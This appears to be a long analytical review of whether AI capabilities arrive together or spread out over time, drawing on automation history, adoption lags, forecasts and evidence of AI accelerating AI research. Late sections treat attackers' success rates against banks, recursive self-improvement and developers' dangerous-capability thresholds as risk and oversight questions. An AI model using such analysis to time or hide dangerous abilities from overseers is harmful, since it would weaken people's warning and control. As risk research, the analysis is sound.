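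*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared several exposure scores with a national survey of US workers. The scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores implied, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules, and people with a lot of autonomy at work used it more.

### Is use spreading?

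A measure of actual use can be repeated, unlike a one-off rating. AI companies measure use by having a language model sort samples of conversations into O\*NET's categories. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sorted about 100,000 conversations that people in the US had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot in the first nine months of 2024. It used a second sample, in which users had clicked thumbs up or down, to see which activities went well. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) applied the same method to the workplace version of Copilot. Comparing the two studies wouldn't isolate progress in AI, because office workers ask for different things than the general public does.

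Anthropic's Economic Index is the more useful series because it has covered the same company's products several times. In data from January 2025, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations. Anthropic later pooled its reports and put the figure at 49%. Anthropic (2026) reports that that figure had barely changed by February 2026, and that almost every task in the new sample had appeared before.

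METR's time horizon more than doubled between the two Claude models released that winter, so we shouldn't conclude that capabilities had stopped spreading. O\*NET's task descriptions are so broad that a task counts as covered once people use Claude for easy versions of it, and progress on harder versions then doesn't change the total. The earlier rise is also poor evidence that new capabilities arrived, because a pooled total can never fall and grows as more people sign up, even if the models stay the same.

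Use of Claude is spreading across tasks in one product and concentrating in another. On Claude.ai, the chat service, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. In the API, through which companies build Claude into their own software, the share of the top ten tasks there rose from 28% in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026. Some of the causes did not require any change in what Claude could do. Programmers moved from the chat service to coding tools that use the API, students were on holiday in some countries, and newcomers asked more personal questions.

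Conversation logs probably also exaggerate how concentrated use is in a few tasks. Bick and colleagues found that the top ten tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in three companies' logs but only 22% in their survey. When someone polishes a paragraph, a classifier can't identify whether the user is a lawyer or a nurse, so it assigns the conversation to a generic activity. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations counted as editing written materials, a task that O\*NET lists for occupations with only 2.4% of workers.

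The survey ran in four waves from August 2025 to May 2026. It asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they used AI for. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it. At least a fifth of workers use AI for just over 40% of individual tasks, and at least half use it for under 3%. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". People who do the same task have access to much the same models, so the large differences in their AI use must come mostly from habits, employers' rules and experience.

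Users expect progress to be broad. Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 regular Claude users how much of their work AI could do now and how much it could do in a year. People in highly exposed occupations expected about the same increase as people in less exposed ones. This fits the rising tide that Mertens and colleagues described, but it is a forecast by enthusiasts. About 30% of them work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

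### What it would take to date arrivals

To find out when AI became capable of each task, researchers would have to test successive models on the same tasks against a fixed threshold. For example, people in the occupation might have to be willing to use at least 80% of the results without edits. Researchers would also have to write concrete versions of each O\*NET entry, with stated lengths, so that a one-page summary and a month of accounts got separate dates. The same judges would have to rate work from old and new models side by side, because standards for acceptable work may rise as people get used to better AI.

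The MIT survey of workers came closest to this, but it had fewer than two scenarios per task, which is enough to measure an average trend but far too few to estimate when AI reached a given success rate on any one task. With 50 scenarios per task, a measured success rate of 80% would have a standard error of about six percentage points, so a study on a fixed budget would have to cover fewer tasks with more scenarios each.

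The sample should include tasks that raters consider out of reach. If no model has passed a task by the end of the study, the results should record it as arriving later. Suppose arrival dates were spread evenly over the 20 years from the start of 2023, and a study ended in December 2026. Only a fifth of the tasks would have known arrival dates, all within four years of each other. Anyone who looked only at those tasks would conclude that arrivals were clustered, when the true spread was five times as wide.

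## What past automation shows

The history of automation covers far more time than any study of AI could, and it includes machines that changed many kinds of work, such as the electric motor and the computer. If earlier technologies had reached most tasks at about the same time, we would have some reason to expect the same of AI.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates the share of tasks that machines had taken over in US private business and in five industries. In private business, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over an average of 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, a rate that halves the remainder every 41 years.

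### Dating tasks with an AI research tool

Official statistics don't record when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that looks up sources and writes a report. For each sector, the tool first listed at least 100 tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today, and that people could in principle do. In car making, these might include assembling engines and installing windscreens. For one year in each decade, the tool then estimated how far businesses had automated each task, as a percentage. The average across tasks is the sector's automated share.

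| Sector | Period | Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Time for the remainder to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 43 years |
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 35 years |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| Software and other publishing | 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 22 years |
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 17 years |

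Even at the computer industry's rate, automating 90% of the remaining tasks would take about 55 years. On these estimates, past automation was very staggered.

However, these are the dates when machines were adopted, not when they first became able to do the tasks. If a machine could do a task in 1960 but cost more than a worker until 1985, the task counts as automated from about 1985. The spread in the table therefore reflects differences in cost and adoption as well as capability.

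The estimates are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. They report 1.6% for retail in their table but under 1% in their text. The tool's published instructions for car making include considering the share of farms that had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agricultural version. If the tool cannot determine when a task changed, it may also spread the change over several decades, which would make automation look smoother than it was.

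Their main conclusion about growth depends heavily on these rates. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Halving the automation rate lowers that minimum to 0.1 points. The estimated gap has also changed between versions of the work. It was 5 points in February 2026, according to Balsinde's summary of a talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*.

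The finding that automation took generations is more robust. Even if the true automation rate in private business were twice the estimate, automating half of the remaining tasks would still take 20 years.

### Why a few remaining tasks can hold back growth

Jones and Tonetti use their estimates in a model of weak links, in which a product needs every task and the scarcest one limits output. How strict the limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. For two tasks with outputs A and B,

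total output = (A^((σ−1)/σ) + B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ = 0.5, this simplifies to

total output = 1 ÷ (1/A + 1/B)

If A is 10 and B is 1, total output is 0.91. Doubling A to 20 raises output only to 0.95, and raising A without limit brings it closer to 1 but never above it. Doubling B to 2, with A still at 10, raises output to 1.67.

The same reasoning gives the effect of unlimited automation on the whole economy. If the automated tasks account for a share s of income, output is multiplied by

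(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Work that machines do without limit | Share of income | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital. They also note that the share of income going to owners of computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has increased enormously. The share should fall when σ is below 1, because a task that becomes abundant also becomes cheap.

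The 19% figure assumes displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the gain would be nearly 50%, according to a rough extension of the model. That is still small for a change that would make every kind of office work practically free.

Economic growth is therefore a poor guide to whether capabilities arrive together. In this model, even if AI became able to do all cognitive work in a single year, the economy would grow much less than most people would expect. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that average US income has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. That steady growth doesn't show that machines became able to do new tasks at a steady pace.

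### Growth in two simulations

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research as well as production. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

In the first simulation, machines keep improving at the pace seen in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides for a talk in May, gives 13% growth by 2040 for a similar scenario, so these figures may change again.

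The simulations don't test whether tasks are automated at the same time, because the spacing between tasks is an assumption. Each new idea makes machines better at every task by the same proportion, but machines start much further behind on some tasks than on others, as in the wide case of the Rasch example. Jones and Tonetti chose the spacing to match the record since 1950 and used it in both simulations, which differ only in how fast machines improve.

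Past data also provide little evidence about whether people will always be needed for the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti ran three versions of each simulation. In one, machines eventually do everything. In another, 3% of tasks always need people, and in the third, the share that needs people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. With past rates of progress, growth is almost identical in all three for about 75 years, so existing data can't show which is right.

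### Could general AI remove the weak links together?

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor argued in July 2026 that the long tail of slow tasks comes from an era of single-purpose machines. The blogger thinks AI crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, when what a system learned on one task began to help with others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. The blogger expects robots to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030. After that, the elasticity between human and machine tasks would hardly matter, because the remaining limits would be constraints such as energy. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

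*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) makes a less ambitious criticism. In the model, new ideas help with all tasks alike, but companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks holding them back. The model also has no separate category for AI that improves AI, or for digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

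Directed research seems the most important of these points for timing. As the easy tasks became cheap, the hard ones would become the most profitable to automate, so developers would put more effort into them. The last capabilities would then arrive closer in time to the others, even if no single general ability produced them all. This effect would be weaker where money isn't the main obstacle, as with drugs that need years of trials.

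The blogger's date for robots is harder to defend because it extends METR's trend from software to physical work, where the evidence is much weaker. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, calming a patient with dementia at night and negotiating a delicate business deal. A general system that worked only through a computer might learn to negotiate, but the other three tasks would still need people. General AI could therefore remove many weak links at once and still leave enough to limit growth.

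### Automation spreading from job to job

Hanson expected tasks to be automated one by one, so he looked for signs that this pattern had broken. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. They asked which features of a job predicted its level of automation, and whether those features changed.

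Twenty-five ordinary job features explained about 55% of the variation. Pay, employment and two published ratings of vulnerability to automation together explained only about 15%, and added little once the 25 features were included. The strongest predictor was whether equipment set the pace of the work. Other important predictors included repeating the same tasks and working indoors in a controlled environment.

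These predictors didn't change over the 20 years, but jobs on average came to look more like the ones machines already did, by about a third of a standard deviation. Automation didn't predict changes in pay or employment. In a note added in May 2025 to *No Recent Automation Revolution* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that, according to Scholl, five more years of data made little difference.

The experts reported no significant rise in the average level of automation, which seems to conflict with Jones and Tonetti's finding that machines kept taking over tasks. In Overcoming Bias' *Automation*, Hanson suggests that the experts' standards may have drifted, so a job that seemed highly automated in 1999 might have seemed ordinary in 2019. The two studies also measure different things, since Jones and Tonetti follow a fixed list of tasks while the experts rated jobs as they were at the time.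 When a machine takes over a task completely, people spend their time on something else, so the job that remains may look no more automated than before.

*Automation As Colonization Wave* (Hanson, 2019) explains the drift by comparing automation to settlers spreading across a continent. Farmers did better near existing towns, where they could sell crops and buy supplies, so new settlements grew up beside old ones. Hanson treats two tasks as neighbours if the same person does both, if one passes information or objects to the other, or if they happen close together. Automating one task tends to make its neighbours more regular. For example, when suppliers send invoices in a standard electronic format, software can match them to orders more easily, which makes the payments easier to automate.

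On this account, automation can keep spreading for decades after the technology stops improving. Adoption also affects capability, because a machine may be able to do a task only after businesses have automated the tasks around it. Narayanan's point was that using an AI system improves it, whereas here adoption makes the work easier for machines.

Hanson's explanation fits the results, but Scholl and Hanson didn't directly measure which tasks were neighbours or which of them firms automated first. The explanation also allows for clusters. Hanson agreed, in reply to a reader, that the process could be lumpier if the landscape were uneven, as when settlers cross a mountain and reach a good valley.

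General AI may also weaken the mechanism. Older software needed invoices in a fixed format, but a language model can often read a crumpled receipt or an untidy email. The more irregularity AI can handle, the less it depends on businesses standardizing the surrounding work first.

### Electric motors in factories

Factory electrification shows how adoption can lag behind capability. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a typical factory worked before electrification. A central steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

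Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Those motors usually had less than one horsepower, but reliable larger ones went on sale in 1885. Printers and makers of cloth and clothing were among the first to adopt them, because they needed clean power and steady speeds.

At first, most factories put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way in one Connecticut textile mill. Factories later gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually put a motor on each machine.

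Around 1900, steam still supplied about 80% of the power used to drive machinery, and electric motors supplied less than 5%, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and by 1929 it supplied about 78%. The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright linked this history to the slow pay-off from computers. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (2003), they report that US manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

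Part of the delay was due to cost rather than habit. In 1891, electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but steam was still cheaper for running the machines in large plants. Once good motors were available, they could turn a loom, a lathe or a printing press, so the ability to drive many kinds of machine electrically arrived within a few years. Factories then took four decades to make full use of it.

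With steam power, the capabilities themselves arrived decades apart, because each new use required a different engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines, but its up-and-down motion was poorly suited to turning machinery. Factories needed smoother rotary engines, and railways needed light, high-pressure ones. Steam engines never became light enough for most ploughing, so many farmers still used horses two hundred years after Newcomen's engine.

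The electric motor is only a limited precedent for general AI, though. It supplied turning power to machines, such as looms, that other people had already designed and that workers still had to tend.

### How long countries take to adopt

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation, and differences between countries for 18%.

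*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Spindles (for spinning) | 1779 | 117 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 years |
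| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

In most of these cases, the technology already worked somewhere, so much of the lag came from slow adoption. But the lag is measured from the invention, which may have been far from good enough for wide use. Fink and colleagues date electric vehicles from a prototype that General Motors built in 1973, decades before electric cars could compete with petrol ones. They date personal computers from the same year, but personal computers spread more than twice as fast. Some of the 37-year lag for electric vehicles was therefore the time engineers needed to improve batteries and lower costs.

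The lags for the internet and 4G are probably better guides for AI than the 41-year average, because people can use a new model on devices and networks they already have. But these lags end when a technology begins to spread in a country, so they exclude the time firms took to reorganise around it, which was the slow part of factory electrification.

### Does the record apply to a general system?

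Most past machines did one kind of task. A combine harvester can't weld a car body, so people had to invent, finance and improve harvesters and welding robots separately. This would have spread the automation of different tasks over many years even if the tasks had all been equally hard. If one AI system can learn many tasks, this reason for staggered arrival largely no longer applies.

The computer is probably the closest precedent. The same computer can run an accounting program or a chess program, but for most of the computer's history, programmers had to write a separate program for each task, so having a general machine didn't make everything possible at once. The same could happen with AI if developers need separate training data for each kind of work, as Epoch AI's contingent explanation implies. If skills carry over well from one kind of work to another, the history of software is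 a poor guide to AI.

Recent evidence suggests that AI is already advancing faster than past automation in some kinds of work. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the failure rate on text-based tasks halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. In Jones and Tonetti's record of private business, the share of tasks that machines hadn't taken over needed 41 years to halve. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures acceptable answers to written scenarios and the second measures actual use. But a gap of around fifteenfold is too large to attribute to that difference, unless slow adoption accounts for most of the 41 years.

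Robots still look much more like earlier machines. Anthropic estimates that they become able to do about 2% of the remaining physical work each year, which is close to Jones and Tonetti's average rate for all private business since 1950.

The order in which machines master tasks has also changed. In Scholl and Hanson's data, jobs that required mathematics or creative thinking were among the least automated, which Hanson explained by saying that simple machines are bad at such work. Language models are now very good at mathematics and are widely used for writing. The job features that predicted automation for 20 years would have been of little use in predicting this. If the change extends to actual use, those features should predict automation somewhat less well in expert reports from the next few years.

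The delays in adoption are more likely to persist, because they came from rebuilding factories, retraining staff and replacing equipment that still worked. A general AI system could shorten some of these delays because, unlike an electric motor, it could help a firm reorganize around it. It could convert the firm's old records, write the software that connects its systems and train its employees.

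## How much warning each pattern gives

If firms adopt AI slowly, workers will have some time to adjust even after it can do their jobs. A bank will have no such delay if criminals start using an AI system the day it comes out. Warning time differs between groups because the threshold that matters to one may be irrelevant to another.

The threshold that matters for workers is usually high. For example, a firm that wants to replace its bookkeepers needs a system that gets the accounts right nearly every time. Workers can respond to a warning sign by retraining or changing jobs, which takes months or years.

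Governments care more about how many tasks AI becomes able to do at the same time. Existing benefits and training schemes might cope if one occupation lost its work, but probably not if half of all occupations did. New laws and programmes are slow to set up.

People who guard against dangerous uses, such as a bank's security staff, have to worry about much lower success rates, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then

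chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a success rate of 10%, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. At 1%, it takes 230 attempts. In METR's software tests, repeated runs on one task mostly all succeeded or all failed, so attacking the same bank 22 times would give less than a 90% chance, but attackers can choose among many banks.

### An economy of ten tasks

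Suppose an economy consists of ten tasks, and AI counts as able to do a task once it succeeds 90% of the time.

| Task | Clustered arrival | Staggered arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a business letter | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| Fixing a software bug | March 2030 | January 2032 |
| Keeping a shop's accounts | May 2030 | January 2034 |
| Improving an AI system | July 2030 | January 2036 |
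| Drafting a contract | September 2030 | January 2038 |
| Breaking into a bank's computers | November 2030 | January 2040 |
| Designing a bridge | January 2031 | January 2042 |
| Managing a building project | March 2031 | January 2044 |
| Teaching a class of children | May 2031 | January 2046 |
| Rewiring an old house | July 2031 | January 2048 |

AI's success rate on each task can rise from 10% to 90% abruptly, over nine months, or gradually, over three years. Lawyers who draft contracts can get warning from their own work, when AI first succeeds at it 10% of the time, or from other people's work, when AI becomes able to translate letters. Contract drafting is the fifth task AI becomes able to do, and at that point AI can do half the economy's tasks, which is the threshold the government is watching for.

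| Pattern | Warning from contract drafting itself | Warning from translation | When attacks on banks succeed 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered, abrupt | 9 months | 8 months | February 2030 |
| Clustered, gradual | 3 years | 8 months | November 2027 |
| Staggered, abrupt | 9 months | 8 years | April 2039 |
| Staggered, gradual | 3 years | 8 years | January 2037 |

When arrivals are clustered and abrupt, nobody gets much warning. AI first translates one letter in ten successfully in April 2029 and can do half of all tasks 17 months later. A lawyer who tested AI every November would find it nearly useless in 2029 and past the threshold in 2030. Retraining wouldn't help much either, since a lawyer who became a teacher would gain only eight months.

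If progress is gradual but arrivals are still clustered, there is plenty of warning. By July 2028, AI succeeds at least 10% of the time on every task, but it passes no threshold until January 2030. For those 18 months, it can help with every task, but unreliably. Managers who ask only whether it can replace anyone would keep concluding that it can't, then have to reverse that conclusion for the whole economy within a year and a half.

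Gradual progress is worse for the bank. Its attackers reach a 10% success rate in November 2027, more than two years before AI can reliably translate a letter. With abrupt progress, they would reach it in February 2030. Gradual progress gives workers a long warning because AI spends years being partly reliable, but attackers can already use it during those years.

When arrivals are staggered and abrupt, long lulls separate them. After AI masters translation in January 2030, it doesn't reach 10% on software bugs until April 2031, so progress seems to stop for 15 months. Programmers could easily take this as evidence that their jobs are safe. Translators have no precedent to learn from, and there may be too few of them to get much help from the government, but electricians can watch AI master nine other tasks over 18 years.

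With staggered and gradual arrivals, most people have years to prepare, but they may stop listening to warnings. Anyone who warned in 2030 that AI would soon teach children would look foolish for 16 years. By 2043, when AI starts to succeed at one lesson in ten, schools might have heard so many false alarms that they ignore a correct warning.

### When early tasks predict later ones

Early arrivals predict later ones well if the lags between tasks stay the same. In the staggered case, a forecaster in 2034 who knew the order of the tasks would have seen three arrivals, spaced two years apart, and could correctly predict the tenth for 2048.

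This fails if different kinds of work improve at different rates, as software and self-driving cars have. The rates can also diverge after someone has measured them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers' recent training hadn't focused on work under those conditions. A lag measured before the acceleration would have been too short afterwards.

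Counting how many tasks AI can do is also misleading when one task matters far more than the rest. If that task is improving AI systems, which is fourth on the list, a government that planned to act once AI could do half of all tasks would act too late.

Suppose that tasks arrive exactly two years apart until January 2036, and that AI's ability to improve AI systems then doubles the pace of progress on everything else. The remaining six tasks arrive a year apart, and the last comes in 2042 instead of 2048. If each further arrival doubles the pace again, the gaps shrink to 12 months, then six, then three, and all ten tasks arrive before January 2038, when only contract drafting was due on the original schedule. Forecasters would have seen no sign of this in the record up to 2036, because the arrivals were evenly spaced. Rewiring houses would probably still come later, since it also requires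 building robots.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Davidson's median estimate of three years for automating the rest of cognitive work relied on this kind of feedback. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether it had begun at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

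The size of the acceleration is less certain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

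If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra explains why. If computing power and better algorithms each contributed half of earlier progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that treats these as equally important,

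pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling the pace with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, but she thinks that the figure may now be about ten, because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

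People outside the company had little warning of this acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the released models alone could look like steady progress with one jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Even the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

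OpenAI's evidence is easier to inspect. In November 2026, its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

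AI may not be the main cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. This explanation fits the timing well. If it is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas it should continue or speed up if AI is doing much of the research.

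Flaws in the measurements could also partly explain the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this accounts for the change.

Google's statements are harder to reconcile. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating parts of it. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The same article reports that the share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44% in April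 to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

Both statements could be true if AI saves engineers a lot of time but experiments and decisions still set the overall pace. The October finding seems the better evidence, because it comes from a formal assessment, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression in an interview. But it describes the lab before most of the Gemini 4 models launched.

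### Harms can come before gains

Jones argues that the weak links that slow AI's economic benefits may also speed up its risks. Large economic gains require machines to take over nearly all the tasks in a chain, but an attacker has to break only one link. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to economic growth, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

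In the weak-links formula, weakening a task lowers output more than strengthening it by the same factor raises output. Suppose a product needs two equally important tasks and σ is 0.5. Output rises by a factor of 1.8 if AI makes one task ten times more productive, but falls by a factor of 5.5 if an attacker cuts that task to a tenth of its usual level.

Productivity statistics can therefore be a late warning. In the ten-task economy with clustered, gradual arrivals, attackers are already a serious threat to banks 26 months before AI passes its first threshold. By then, firms would have gained something from an unreliable assistant, but probably too little for statisticians to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

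Real economic statistics also showed no large effect of AI on GDP or employment as of October 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By then, developers had already added safeguards to their models because of the harm people could do with them.

### Thresholds that developers have declared

Developers' safety policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance, so the dates when developers act on those thresholds are a rough test of whether such abilities arrive together.

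Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions over biology first. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. About seven months later, in February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as highly capable in cybersecurity for the first time. In November 2026, 18 months after its decision on biology, Anthropic said it might imminently meet its threshold for AI research.

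The last date may be too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, AI research would come only 14 months after biology.

The arrival of three very different abilities within 18 months is weaker evidence of clustering than it seems. Companies write thresholds for dangers they expect fairly soon, so abilities that are decades away are left out. The biology and cybersecurity dates are also when the companies became worried enough to take precautions, not when anyone showed that a model could do the dangerous task.

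That caution gives more warning, because the safeguards can come before the ability. The threshold for AI research is less useful for warning. Anthropic can declare it met as soon as it expects the pace of progress to double. But if the company waits to observe the doubling, it needs months of data to be sure, and the acceleration is already under way during that time.

### How forecasters have done

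People can also get warning from forecasts without waiting for a sign. In October 2026, Todd compared about 18 months of predictions with what happened. They included his own predictions from a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
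| Length of software task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

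Forecast errors were much larger for some abilities than for others. In log-odds, AI's score on FrontierMath exceeded Todd's forecast by 3.5, while AI's share of work tasks exceeded the usual forecast by only 0.4. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Forecasters were therefore wrong about both the overall pace and how far mathematics would pull ahead of other work.

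Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores looked like slow progress when they were early in a steady climb. People would miss the warning in the gradual cases above for the same reason.

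Governments also need to know how people will react, which is harder to predict. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early scenario by Kokotajlo. Most of the scenario's technical predictions held up, such as chatbots developing into agents, but most of its political and cultural ones did not.

### Measurements that would give earlier warning

Developers could report the abilities of their unreleased models, at least to governments and outside evaluators. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic in data that the public couldn't see, so publishing an overall capability score for internal models every few months would have warned everyone else earlier. Companies would object that this helps competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions, but a single score reveals much less than the details of training.

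Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a certain pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. He expects "transformative capabilities" to appear as loss enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A model series would take about 11 months to cross a window that wide at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but only about seven weeks at the pace since February 2026. A limit based on loss would therefore have to be set well above the dangerous level to leave any time for preparation.

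Developers also can't tell from loss which abilities to prepare for. Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them today. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

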